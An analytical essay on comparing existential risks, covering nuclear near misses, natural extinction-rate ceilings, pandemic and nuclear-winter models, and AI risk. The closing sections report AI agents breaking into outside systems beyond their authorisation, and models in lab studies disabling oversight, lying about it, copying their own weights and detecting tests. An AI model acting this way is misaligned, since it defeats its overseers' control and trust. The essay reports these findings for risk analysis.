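Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely, even if it would not cause the catastrophe itself. His main example is war between great powers. He estimates that if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear. He puts the total risk at one in six, so this reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. He attributes only 0.1 points to nuclear war itself, so the nuclear war entry in a table of hazards would be about a seventeenth of the reduction he thinks peace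 between the great powers could achieve.

His total already includes the 1.7 points. War could lead rival governments to rush unsafe AI into use or to build biological weapons, and the figures for AI and pandemics already include the risk from those cases, so adding the 1.7 points again would count that risk twice.

A security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, lowers the risk from several hazards. Ord's examples include strong institutions and peace between great powers. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) adds the ability of large groups to work well together. In a pandemic, for instance, individuals have to change their habits, scientists coordinate research, and governments agree on policy. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, foresight and capacity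 to coordinate when it faces a threat of extinction. Safe, powerful AI would also be a security factor if it could automate measures against other catastrophes, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests.

Ord nevertheless prefers work targeted at particular hazards, because broad goods such as peace and education are much less neglected. Suppose that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk due to great-power war if spent on diplomacy, or 1 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics if spent on biosecurity. On his figures, diplomacy would cut total risk by 0.017 percentage points and biosecurity by 0.033. To match biosecurity, diplomacy would have to remove about 2 per cent of the war risk, yet $1 billion would increase world spending on peace by a much smaller proportion than spending on biosecurity. This is a good reason for small donors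 to prefer targeted work, but a weaker one for a great power, which can affect the chance of war through its own decisions.

### Three chances to stop an extinction

A single hazard can also be stopped at several points. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three stages. A disaster starts, it spreads worldwide, and it kills the last survivors. Prevention works at the start, response keeps a disaster from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. The probability of extinction is then:

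p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the disaster starts, g the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global. If a pandemic has a 20 per cent chance of starting, a 10 per cent chance of then becoming global and a 5 per cent chance of then killing everybody, the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk, but a cut of one percentage point reduces the risk more when the probability is smaller. Lowering c from 20 to 19 per cent brings the risk down to 0.095 per cent, while lowering e from 5 to 4 per cent brings it down to 0.08 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability a given amount of money can halve the most times.

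A probability close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and very little on containing the damage. When every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should support all three, because the easiest improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may be spent before that happens, so it can reasonably all go to the most promising layer.

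The best split of effort depends on how the hazard spreads and how it would reach everyone. An epidemic grows step by step, so people have time to respond, and detecting it early helps a lot. A nuclear war can begin with a few people's decisions and offers few chances to intervene. An AI trying to kill every human might anticipate survivors' plans and hunt the survivors down, so ordinary shelters would give much less protection and more of the effort has to go into prevention.

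Resilience can still compete with work on the largest hazard because it protects against several hazards at once. Suppose a programme of refuges and emergency food halved the existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war but did nothing about AI. On Ord's figures, it would remove about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, as much as cutting the AI risk by 17 per cent. It is uncertain whether refuges could achieve that. Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little protection because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some.

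No single region protects against every global disaster. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would fare in nuclear wars, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and other disasters, found that Australia is resilient to the widest range of them but would still depend on trade and international cooperation. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help against many hazards, though some of these qualities conflict.

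The formula also treats each disaster separately, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that layers and hazards interact. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could delay research on a treatment but could also make a terrorist attack harder. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

### The case against ranking by hazard

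Some researchers think these interactions are the main danger and that a list of hazards hides them. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that the field concentrates on hazards and neglects vulnerability and exposure. Vulnerability is whatever lets a shock do severe damage, such as a food system with no reserves, and exposure is how many people and systems the shock can reach. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) also calls for risk assessments to cover vulnerability, exposure and how societies respond.

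A list that treats each risk separately can miss the danger of several striking together. In a simple model, three kinds of shock each have an independent 10 per cent chance of striking in a given decade. Civilisation can absorb any one, but two in the same decade would cause permanent collapse.

Exactly two strike: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%  
All three strike: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%  
Total risk of collapse: 2.8%

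An analyst who scored each shock by its chance of causing collapse alone would give all three zero. Removing any one shock would lower the total risk from 2.8 to 1 per cent, so an analyst who scored each by that reduction would give it 1.8 points. These scores add up to 5.4 points, nearly twice the total risk, so they can't be shares of it. Making civilisation strong enough to absorb two shocks would cut the risk further than removing one shock would, to 0.1 per cent.

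Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the decisive type, a very capable system causes a sudden catastrophe, for example by taking control. In the accumulative type, many lesser harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until society collapses irreversibly after a shock it could otherwise have survived. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe harms that could build up, including concentration of power, growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction, and dependence on machines for thinking people used to do themselves. None of these harms requires any one AI system to misbehave. Competition between developers and failures of coordination worsen all of them and also make sudden disasters more likely.

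Accepting this need not mean ignoring particular doomsday scenarios while society repairs its weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point in response to the claim that human frailty lies behind AI risk and so deserves the attention instead. It argues that society can work on both frailty and extreme scenarios, and that guarding against frailty may itself require studying those scenarios. It also warns that tracing every technological harm back to some human failing makes it impossible to distinguish between dangers. The term "vulnerability" could have the same problem if it comes to cover everything that might go wrong.

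People who rank hazards can also answer much of the criticism by scoring actions instead, according to how much each would lower the total risk. A food reserve, a peace treaty and an AI safety programme can then appear on the same list. This method finds the right answer in the three-shock example because we know that two shocks are enough to cause collapse, but nobody knows how many it would take in the real world. The critics are right that hazard scores leave something out, but they haven't shown how large the omission is, or that correcting it would move money away from the hazards now at the top.

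### Deadlines and the arrival of advanced AI

Ord suggests giving extra attention to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. A sharp risk is one that is likely to strike without smaller disasters first as a warning. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* criticizes him for not explaining how much weight these features deserve.

A hazard doesn't add more to total risk just because it comes earlier. If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in the 2030s and another in the 2080s, its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and the order of the two risks makes no difference. The earlier catastrophe would take away fifty more years, which matter little to someone who values a very long future but more to someone who counts only people alive today.

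The stronger reason to start with the earlier hazard is that work on it has to happen before it arrives. Suppose that hazard A will strike, if at all, in five years and hazard B in ten. Each carries a 10 per cent risk, and each year of a team's work on a hazard removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

Five years on A, then five on B: total risk 11.5%  
All ten years on B: total risk 13.1%

The team should begin with A, even though the two hazards are equally large and equally tractable at the start. But if work on either hazard took seven years to produce any results, A's deadline would be too close for the work to help, and the team should spend all ten years on B.

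In 2026 some forecasters expect AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work within a few years, while others do not expect it before the middle of the century. How much this disagreement affects the ranking depends on how dangerous such AI would be on arrival. One forecaster might give it an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and another 15 per cent. For comparison, Ord's 3.3 per cent for engineered pandemics is about 0.33 per cent per decade if spread evenly over the century.

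| Risk of catastrophe when advanced AI arrives | Risk this decade, early forecast | Risk this decade, late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.15% |

If the risk on arrival is 10 per cent, AI is the larger danger this decade under both forecasts, and pandemics would rank first only if AI's chance of arriving within ten years were below about 3 per cent. If the risk on arrival is 1 per cent, the order depends on the forecast, and AI ranks first only if that chance is above a third. The pandemic figure is also uncertain, and it would be higher if AI helped attackers make pathogens.

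The arrival date of advanced AI has a clearer effect on the choice of projects within AI safety. Teaching students who will be ready to do research in eight years is worth little if advanced AI arrives in three, but may be among the best projects if it arrives in thirty. When a hazard is distant and hard to predict, Ord favours building knowledge and capacity over direct work. Someone unsure of the date has a reason to give extra weight to the possibility that AI arrives early, because if it arrives late, other people will have decades to add money and researchers. That reason is weaker for slow-growing projects, because their benefits would have decades to build up if AI arrived late.

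## What humanity's survival so far and its near misses show

Ranking hazards requires estimating how likely each one is to end humanity. There are no past human extinctions to count, but people have survived natural hazards for a very long time, which limits how dangerous those hazards can be. For hazards that people have created, the closest thing to a record is the accidents and false alarms that might have ended much worse.

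### A ceiling on natural risk

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, ask how probable such a long run would be at different levels of natural risk. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that:

Chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

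At 1 in 14,000 a year: e^(−200,000/14,000) = e^(−14.3), or about 1 in 1.6 million  
At 1 in 87,000 a year: e^(−200,000/87,000) = e^(−2.3), or about 1 in 10

They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, those rates come to about 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. If the record starts earlier, the ceiling is lower:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving | Yearly rate that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
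|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row should be read with some caution, because for much of those two million years the genus had several species and could survive the loss of any one, whereas today it has only one.

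These figures show how likely our survival record would be at a given extinction rate. To work out how probable the rate itself is, we also need to know how plausible it seemed before we considered the record. Someone who initially thought the rate was either 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 100 million, with equal probability, should end up giving the higher rate a probability of about 9 per cent.

The method covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has thought of, and its results are consistent with other data. The highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, which gives a typical species a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Only very large volcanic eruptions are frequent enough to come near the ceiling, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate.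 But human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba 74,000 years ago, so eruptions of that size probably don't threaten extinction.

The ceiling applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or weakened. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation is fragile in ways early human societies were not. Modern travel could also carry a natural disease everywhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the point about travel. But modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old extinction risk from natural disease by at least 14 for it to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, or by 870 if the tightest ceiling is right.

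### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody can live in a world where humans have died out, so every observer looks back on a history of survival, however dangerous that history was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophe. In their example, there is an even chance of a Toba-sized eruption in a million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Imagine 200 planets like that:

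No eruption: 100 planets, with people still alive on all 100  
Eruption: 100 planets, with people still alive on 10  
Inhabited planets with an eruption in their past: 10 out of 110, or 9 per cent

Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from the histories of inhabited planets would get 9 per cent, when the true chance is 50 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this effect could distort their ceiling. They supposed that a species needs a further development, such as language or science, before it can study its past. If that development occurs randomly at a constant rate, the strict ceiling rises only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even if science normally takes billions of years to appear. The shift is small because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science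 would have done so very early and would look back on roughly 1,000 years of survival rather than 200,000.

They also modelled the appearance of science using a rate that rises over time, a series of random steps, and a fixed waiting time. If science cannot appear until about 200,000 years have passed, humanity's survival record is useless for estimating the extinction rate, because every scientist would look back on a record at least that long. Models with a steeply rising rate or many steps come close to this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who allows for that much luck should also allow for the chance that science came early. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early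 as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing does not look fixed.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction. We can see why by comparing the 200 planets above with 200 safer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 10 per cent.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
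|---|---|---|
| Planets where people are still alive | 110 of 200 | 182 of 200 |
| Share of those with no eruption in their past | 91% | 99% |
| Share of all 200 with people and no eruption | 50% | 90% |

A safer planet is 1.8 times as likely as a dangerous one to have both a quiet history and living people, which is exactly the ratio we would get if eruptions never killed anybody. If we look only at inhabited planets, a quiet history seems to be weak evidence of safety, because it is nearly as common on the dangerous ones as on the safer ones. But that comparison leaves out the fact that people are much more likely to be alive on the safer planets.

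Researchers disagree about whether to count our own existence as evidence. Thomas thinks we should, because what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could easily have had different evidence. The dispute hardly affects a ranking of hazards, since the correction is less than twofold in the constant-rate model.

### Eighty years of nuclear weapons

The same formula gives almost no information about newer hazards. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and an extinction rate of 1 in 35 a year, or about 94 per cent a century, would have left humanity a 1-in-10 chance of surviving that long. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but survival alone is only weak evidence against it. We also can't use it to distinguish between more realistic figures. Humanity would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting this far if nuclear war carried a 0.1 per cent risk of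 extinction a century, and about a 92 per cent chance if the risk were 10 per cent.

Engineered pathogens are newer still, and no AI system capable of taking over the world has existed yet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no historical record of extinction-level biological threats, so in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* they used surveys, earlier risk assessments and simple models. Past epidemics are a limited guide to engineered ones because nobody designed their pathogens to spread or kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that diseases brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, and that disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

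Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy thought a nuclear war had at least a one in three chance of happening, and perhaps as much as one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least:

1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3,000

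That is more than four times their strict ceiling on natural risk. However, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was probably an unusually dangerous year. If we assume the other years carried no risk and spread the 1962 risk over all 81 years, it comes to about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is below the 1 in 87,000 ceiling but above the one based on the whole genus.

### Nuclear alarms

Because the record is so short, researchers study the occasions when nuclear war nearly began. During the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* describes how American ships dropped small practice depth charges to force one of the submarines to the surface. Its commander,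 Valentin Savitsky, believed he was under attack, did not know whether a world war had started, and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who persuaded him to surface and ask Moscow for orders instead.

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* presents Kennedy's odds as a summary of incidents like this one. Bennett points out that Kennedy could not have known about the torpedo when he gave those odds.

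Two more alarms occurred in the autumn of 1983. In September, a Soviet early-warning centre received a false signal that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. In November, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a surprise attack and raised the alert level of their nuclear forces. Bennett notes that Western leaders apparently did not know how seriously the Soviets took the exercise.

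The number of near misses depends on the definition, and experts disagree about what counts as one (Chatham House, 2022). *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. Bennett lists 14 situations that could have led to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (though his text says 13), and another 12 in which leaders considered using them. He includes Britain's decision to send ships carrying nuclear weapons to the Falklands War in 1982, which Lewis and colleagues leave out. He counts the Cuban crisis as one situation, although it included 12 separate incidents. Most of the known cases are American, partly because the United States has declassified the most documents. Bennett therefore treats the known cases as a minimum.

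These lists give a rough idea of how often the first step towards an accidental nuclear war occurs. The incidents in *Too Close for Comfort* average about one every five years from 1945 to 2014, but four of the 13 happened in October and November 1962, so they are not independent. We can't tell from the lists how often an alarm would lead to a launch, how often a launch would lead to a full-scale war, or how often such a war would kill everyone, chiefly through nuclear winter. Bennett can't even determine how likely nuclear use was on Savitsky's submarine. Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of its three senior officers to object at first, which might suggest a one in three chance, but perhaps he usually won such arguments. Nobody knows how the Americans would have responded to a nuclear torpedo.

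Thirteen incidents without a nuclear explosion are compatible with very different levels of danger. If each had a 16 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of getting through all 13 without one would still be about 10 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be 88 per cent.

### Luck or working safeguards

People draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Lewis and colleagues think the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying instructions. Many people in countries with nuclear weapons think the decades without nuclear war show that deterrence works. On this view, a false alarm that ends without a launch shows that the system can correct errors. For example, the requirement that Savitsky get Arkhipov's agreement was a safeguard.

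Near misses are evidence for different things depending on what stopped them. The United States has had 36 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons. Several set off the weapons' conventional explosives, but none caused a nuclear explosion. Engineers had fitted the weapons with several safety devices to prevent one, so these accidents are fairly good evidence that the safeguards work. The false alarm of September 1983 is better evidence of luck, because so much depended on one man's judgement. 80,000 Hours describes an episode from the Cuban crisis that also suggests luck. American leaders had agreed to invade Cuba without another meeting if anyone shot down one of their spy planes. When that happened, Kennedy called a meeting anyway and decided against invading.

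Safeguards may also be weakest in a crisis, when they matter most. Bennett explains that commanders then have less time to decide, some safeguards are relaxed, and people are more inclined to interpret a warning as a real attack. A false alarm handled safely in a quiet year is therefore weak evidence that officers would handle one safely in a crisis.

A near miss can also make later ones less likely. Airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced accidents by studying incidents, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments have strong reasons to hide nuclear incidents, which makes it harder for anyone else to learn from them.

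### Escapes from laboratories

Biological accidents raise similar questions. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared about twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, but a virus passing between people would have changed much more in that time. Many virologists therefore suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, although its origin remains disputed. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

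The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak shows that dangerous microbes can escape from a weapons programme, and the 1977 influenza outbreak, if it began in a laboratory, would show that an escaped virus can spread worldwide. But two cases can't show how likely an escape is to cause extinction, or how often escapes happen, especially when governments conceal them. The 1977 influenza was fairly mild, partly because most people over about 25 had some immunity, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to be extremely lethal and also spread very easily. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* suggests that such a pathogen could leak from gain-of-function research, in which scientists give microbes new abilities, but past accidents can't show how often laboratories will create one.

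Scientists have worked with dangerous microbes for decades without a known leak causing a global catastrophe, which is some evidence that containment usually works. Containment failed at Sverdlovsk, though, and the outbreak stayed local largely because the microbe that escaped does not spread easily between people. The same failure with a contagious and equally lethal pathogen could have been far worse.

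### AI agents outside their authorised scope

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators had authorised. Some had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests.

These cases are direct evidence that the first step towards losing control of an AI system can happen in practice. Estimating how often it happens would also require knowing how many comparable tasks agents completed without breaking the rules. The cases also don't show how likely this step is to lead to extinction, because an agent that breaks into a computer during a test may not be trying to gain lasting power over people, and may be unable to.

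The rate may also change quickly, because developers replace their AI systems within months, whereas natural hazards stayed much the same for the 200,000 years humans faced them. A newer system might follow instructions more reliably, or it might be better at getting past the barriers meant to contain it.

As with the nuclear alarms, the incidents may reflect luck or working safeguards, depending on what limited the harm. An incident is evidence for the safeguards if monitoring designed for the purpose caught the agent and stopped it. If the agent stopped only because it had finished its task, the developer was lucky that the task didn't require anything worse.

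## What models and experiments show about each hazard

A near miss matters to extinction risk only if the disaster it nearly caused could have killed everyone. To find out whether a hazard could do that, researchers look for a chain of causes leading from a war, an outbreak or an AI system to the death of the last survivors. They have physical models of nuclear war, a few small experiments on biology and AI, and an unsettled philosophical argument about whether very capable AI systems would seek power.

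### From warheads to famine

Nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon thinks environmental damage and social breakdown could kill up to ten times as many, according to the abstract of his upcoming lecture, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026). He adds that estimates of how many people would die in total range from nobody to everyone on Earth.

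The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress requested, divides the path from explosions to famine into steps. The heat of an explosion starts fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts others by wrecking buildings. If there is plenty to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which carries soot upwards in a strong column of hot air.

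The damage depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain and other processes clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, where air mixes very little between layers, it can block sunlight for years. The land then cools, rainfall changes, the ozone layer thins and crops fail. How many people starve depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two teams that reach very different results. Xia and colleagues estimate that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the consequences would be milder. Toon estimates that about 68 times as much soot would reach the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power as Reisner does.

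Xia and colleagues estimated how much food each person would have if people shared it equally, ate the crops now fed to livestock and wasted nothing at home. With 47 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, everyone would have about 2,380 kilocalories a day in the second year, which is enough to live on. With 150 million tonnes, they would have about 1,080, which is less than a body uses at rest.

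Newer studies haven't resolved the disagreement, because they tend to assume an amount of soot rather than estimate how much a war would produce. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports on a University of Exeter model of a small nuclear war in eastern Europe. With an assumed 5 million tonnes of soot, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, and disruption lasts about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) simulates the effects of 5 and 150 million tonnes, and finds thousands of extra skin cancer deaths even in the smaller case.

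The National Academies committee concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would react. Uncertainty grows with each step in this sequence, so nobody can predict precisely what a particular war would do. The committee ran no models itself and did not consider radioactive fallout. It recommended that teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

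It also describes the wars assumed in many earlier studies as unrealistically large. Its own largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, with the caveat that the real number could be higher or lower. Xia and colleagues' worst case involves about 4,400 explosions, more than twice as many.

Even that worst case is far from extinction, because 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Food would be shared unequally, so some people would starve, but others would have enough to survive. In the same model, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish is 24 per cent above normal in the second year. For humanity to go extinct, something else would have to kill the survivors in places like Australia.

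### A risk of six in a trillion

One calculation, posted on an online forum, tries to follow the chain all the way to extinction. It puts the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction at about 6 in a trillion (10¹²) per year between 2025 and 2050. Part of it multiplies three probabilities:

Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year: 1.31%  
The world then produces too little food: 4.22%  
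Humanity then dies out: 1 in 1,000,000  
Product: 0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A separate estimate, based on soldiers' deaths in past wars, is much lower, at 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The calculation uses the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is 5.9 × 10⁻¹².

The probabilities of nuclear use and food shortage can't change the answer very much. The 1.31 per cent annual probability of nuclear use comes from a forecasting website and is close to the historical record of nuclear attacks in one year out of 79. If nuclear use were certain every year, the product would rise 76-fold. The 4.22 per cent probability that an attack causes a worldwide food shortage depends on how many warheads explode, how many hit cities and how much soot they send up. If every attack caused such a shortage, the product would rise only 24-fold. So the dispute between Toon and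 Reisner has a very large effect on the estimated number of deaths, but a much smaller one on this estimate of extinction.

The one-in-a-million figure matters far more, and it has the weakest basis. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of dying out in an average year, but a year of worldwide food shortage after a nuclear war would not be average. Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. His guess is 10 to 100 times higher than one in a million, but it is for a worse winter than the one in the calculation, where about 84 million tonnes is enough to cause a food shortage.

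Using the geometric mean also makes the result much lower. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should use their ordinary average, which is about 47 times higher. The table shows how these choices affect a comparison with AI. The forum calculation puts extinction risk from AI at 1 in 100,000 a year. It starts from the same mammal lifespan, then raises the risk tenfold based on judgement.

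| Assumption | Yearly extinction risk from nuclear war | How many times larger the AI figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 5.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 million |
| Ordinary average of the two estimates | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 36,000 |
| No estimate from past wars | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 18,000 |
| The same, and 1 food shortage in 10,000 ends in extinction | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 |
| The same, but 1 in 100 does | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |

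AI ranks first in every row, but its lead shrinks from 1.7 million times to almost nothing when two inputs change. For Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, 0.1 per cent a century, to be right, about one food shortage in 55 would have to end in existential catastrophe. His figure also covers unrecoverable collapse, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone. Nobody has data to show whether the true share is nearer 1 in 55 or 1 in a million.

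The calculation also leaves collapse out of the multiplication, on the grounds that deaths in past wars already include those from hunger and disease. But past wars are a poor guide to the failures a nuclear war could cause today. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that food, water, energy and finance are now so closely linked that even a limited nuclear war could cause failures far from any explosion.

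I trust the calculation more on famine than on extinction. If the yearly risk stays constant, its inputs imply about a 5 per cent chance per century that nuclear war leaves the world with too little food.

### Why a deadly pathogen is not enough

Even an extremely lethal and very contagious pathogen might not cause extinction. If it infected 99 per cent of people and killed 99 per cent of those, about 160 million would survive. If it infected everyone and killed 99.9 per cent, about 8 million would survive.

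Several things make it hard for a disease to kill the last few per cent of people. Some people live in remote places or could cut themselves off. People who see others dying change how they behave, and governments close borders. Some people may resist an infection that kills their neighbours, and doctors have time to develop treatments if the disease spreads slowly. Extinction would require all of these defences to fail everywhere, and then the scattered survivors would have to die out too. An attacker who wanted extinction might try to get around the defences, so they don't guarantee survival.

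No ethical experiment can test those later steps. Researchers have instead studied a much earlier step, whether AI helps people with little training do laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI and others with only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people.

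The novices with AI did somewhat better on individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included no effect. If that advantage held for each of three tasks in a row, succeeding at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The main outcome showed no sign of such a gain, but so few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed it. Even if AI doubled a novice's chance of completing them, from 3 to 6 per cent, the AI group would still do worse than the other group about one time in eight by luck.

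The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes mixed evidence on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons. One study found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks related to acquiring them, while earlier studies found little or no effect. OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, but advising on a procedure is easier than carrying it out by hand. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

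The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. A trial of novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which group would gain more. Researchers often have to test harmless substitutes for the work that worries them because of legal limits and the danger of publishing harmful information.

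Even a perfect trial would cover only a small part of the path to extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* gives the extinction risk as p = c × g × e, and AI help for novices mainly affects c, the chance that a disaster starts. If c rose 1.4-fold and nothing else changed, the extinction risk would also rise 1.4-fold, but the trial doesn't measure how large that risk was to begin with.

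### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In a 2025 study, the American research institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to do so by any of these routes, but it couldn't rule it out. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people so that they didn't stop it, and keep running without human maintenance.

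An AI system that used nuclear warheads or viruses would also leave many survivors after its first attack, but unlike soot or a virus, it could find and kill them.

Bengio and colleagues examine an earlier stage, when humans lose control of AI. They think this would require AI systems that can undermine human control, that tend to use that ability harmfully, and that people have given enough access to do damage. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in extinction.

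Laboratory studies have found early signs of the abilities AI models would need to escape human control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good safety test results may not show how they will behave in ordinary use.

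In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough, or combine these abilities well enough, to escape human control. Developers have since disclosed break-ins by AI agents, so that assessment is already somewhat dated. But the report's main reservation was that there was too little evidence to tell whether behaviour seen in today's systems would grow into a loss of control in more capable ones, and that is still true.

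### Would capable systems seek power?

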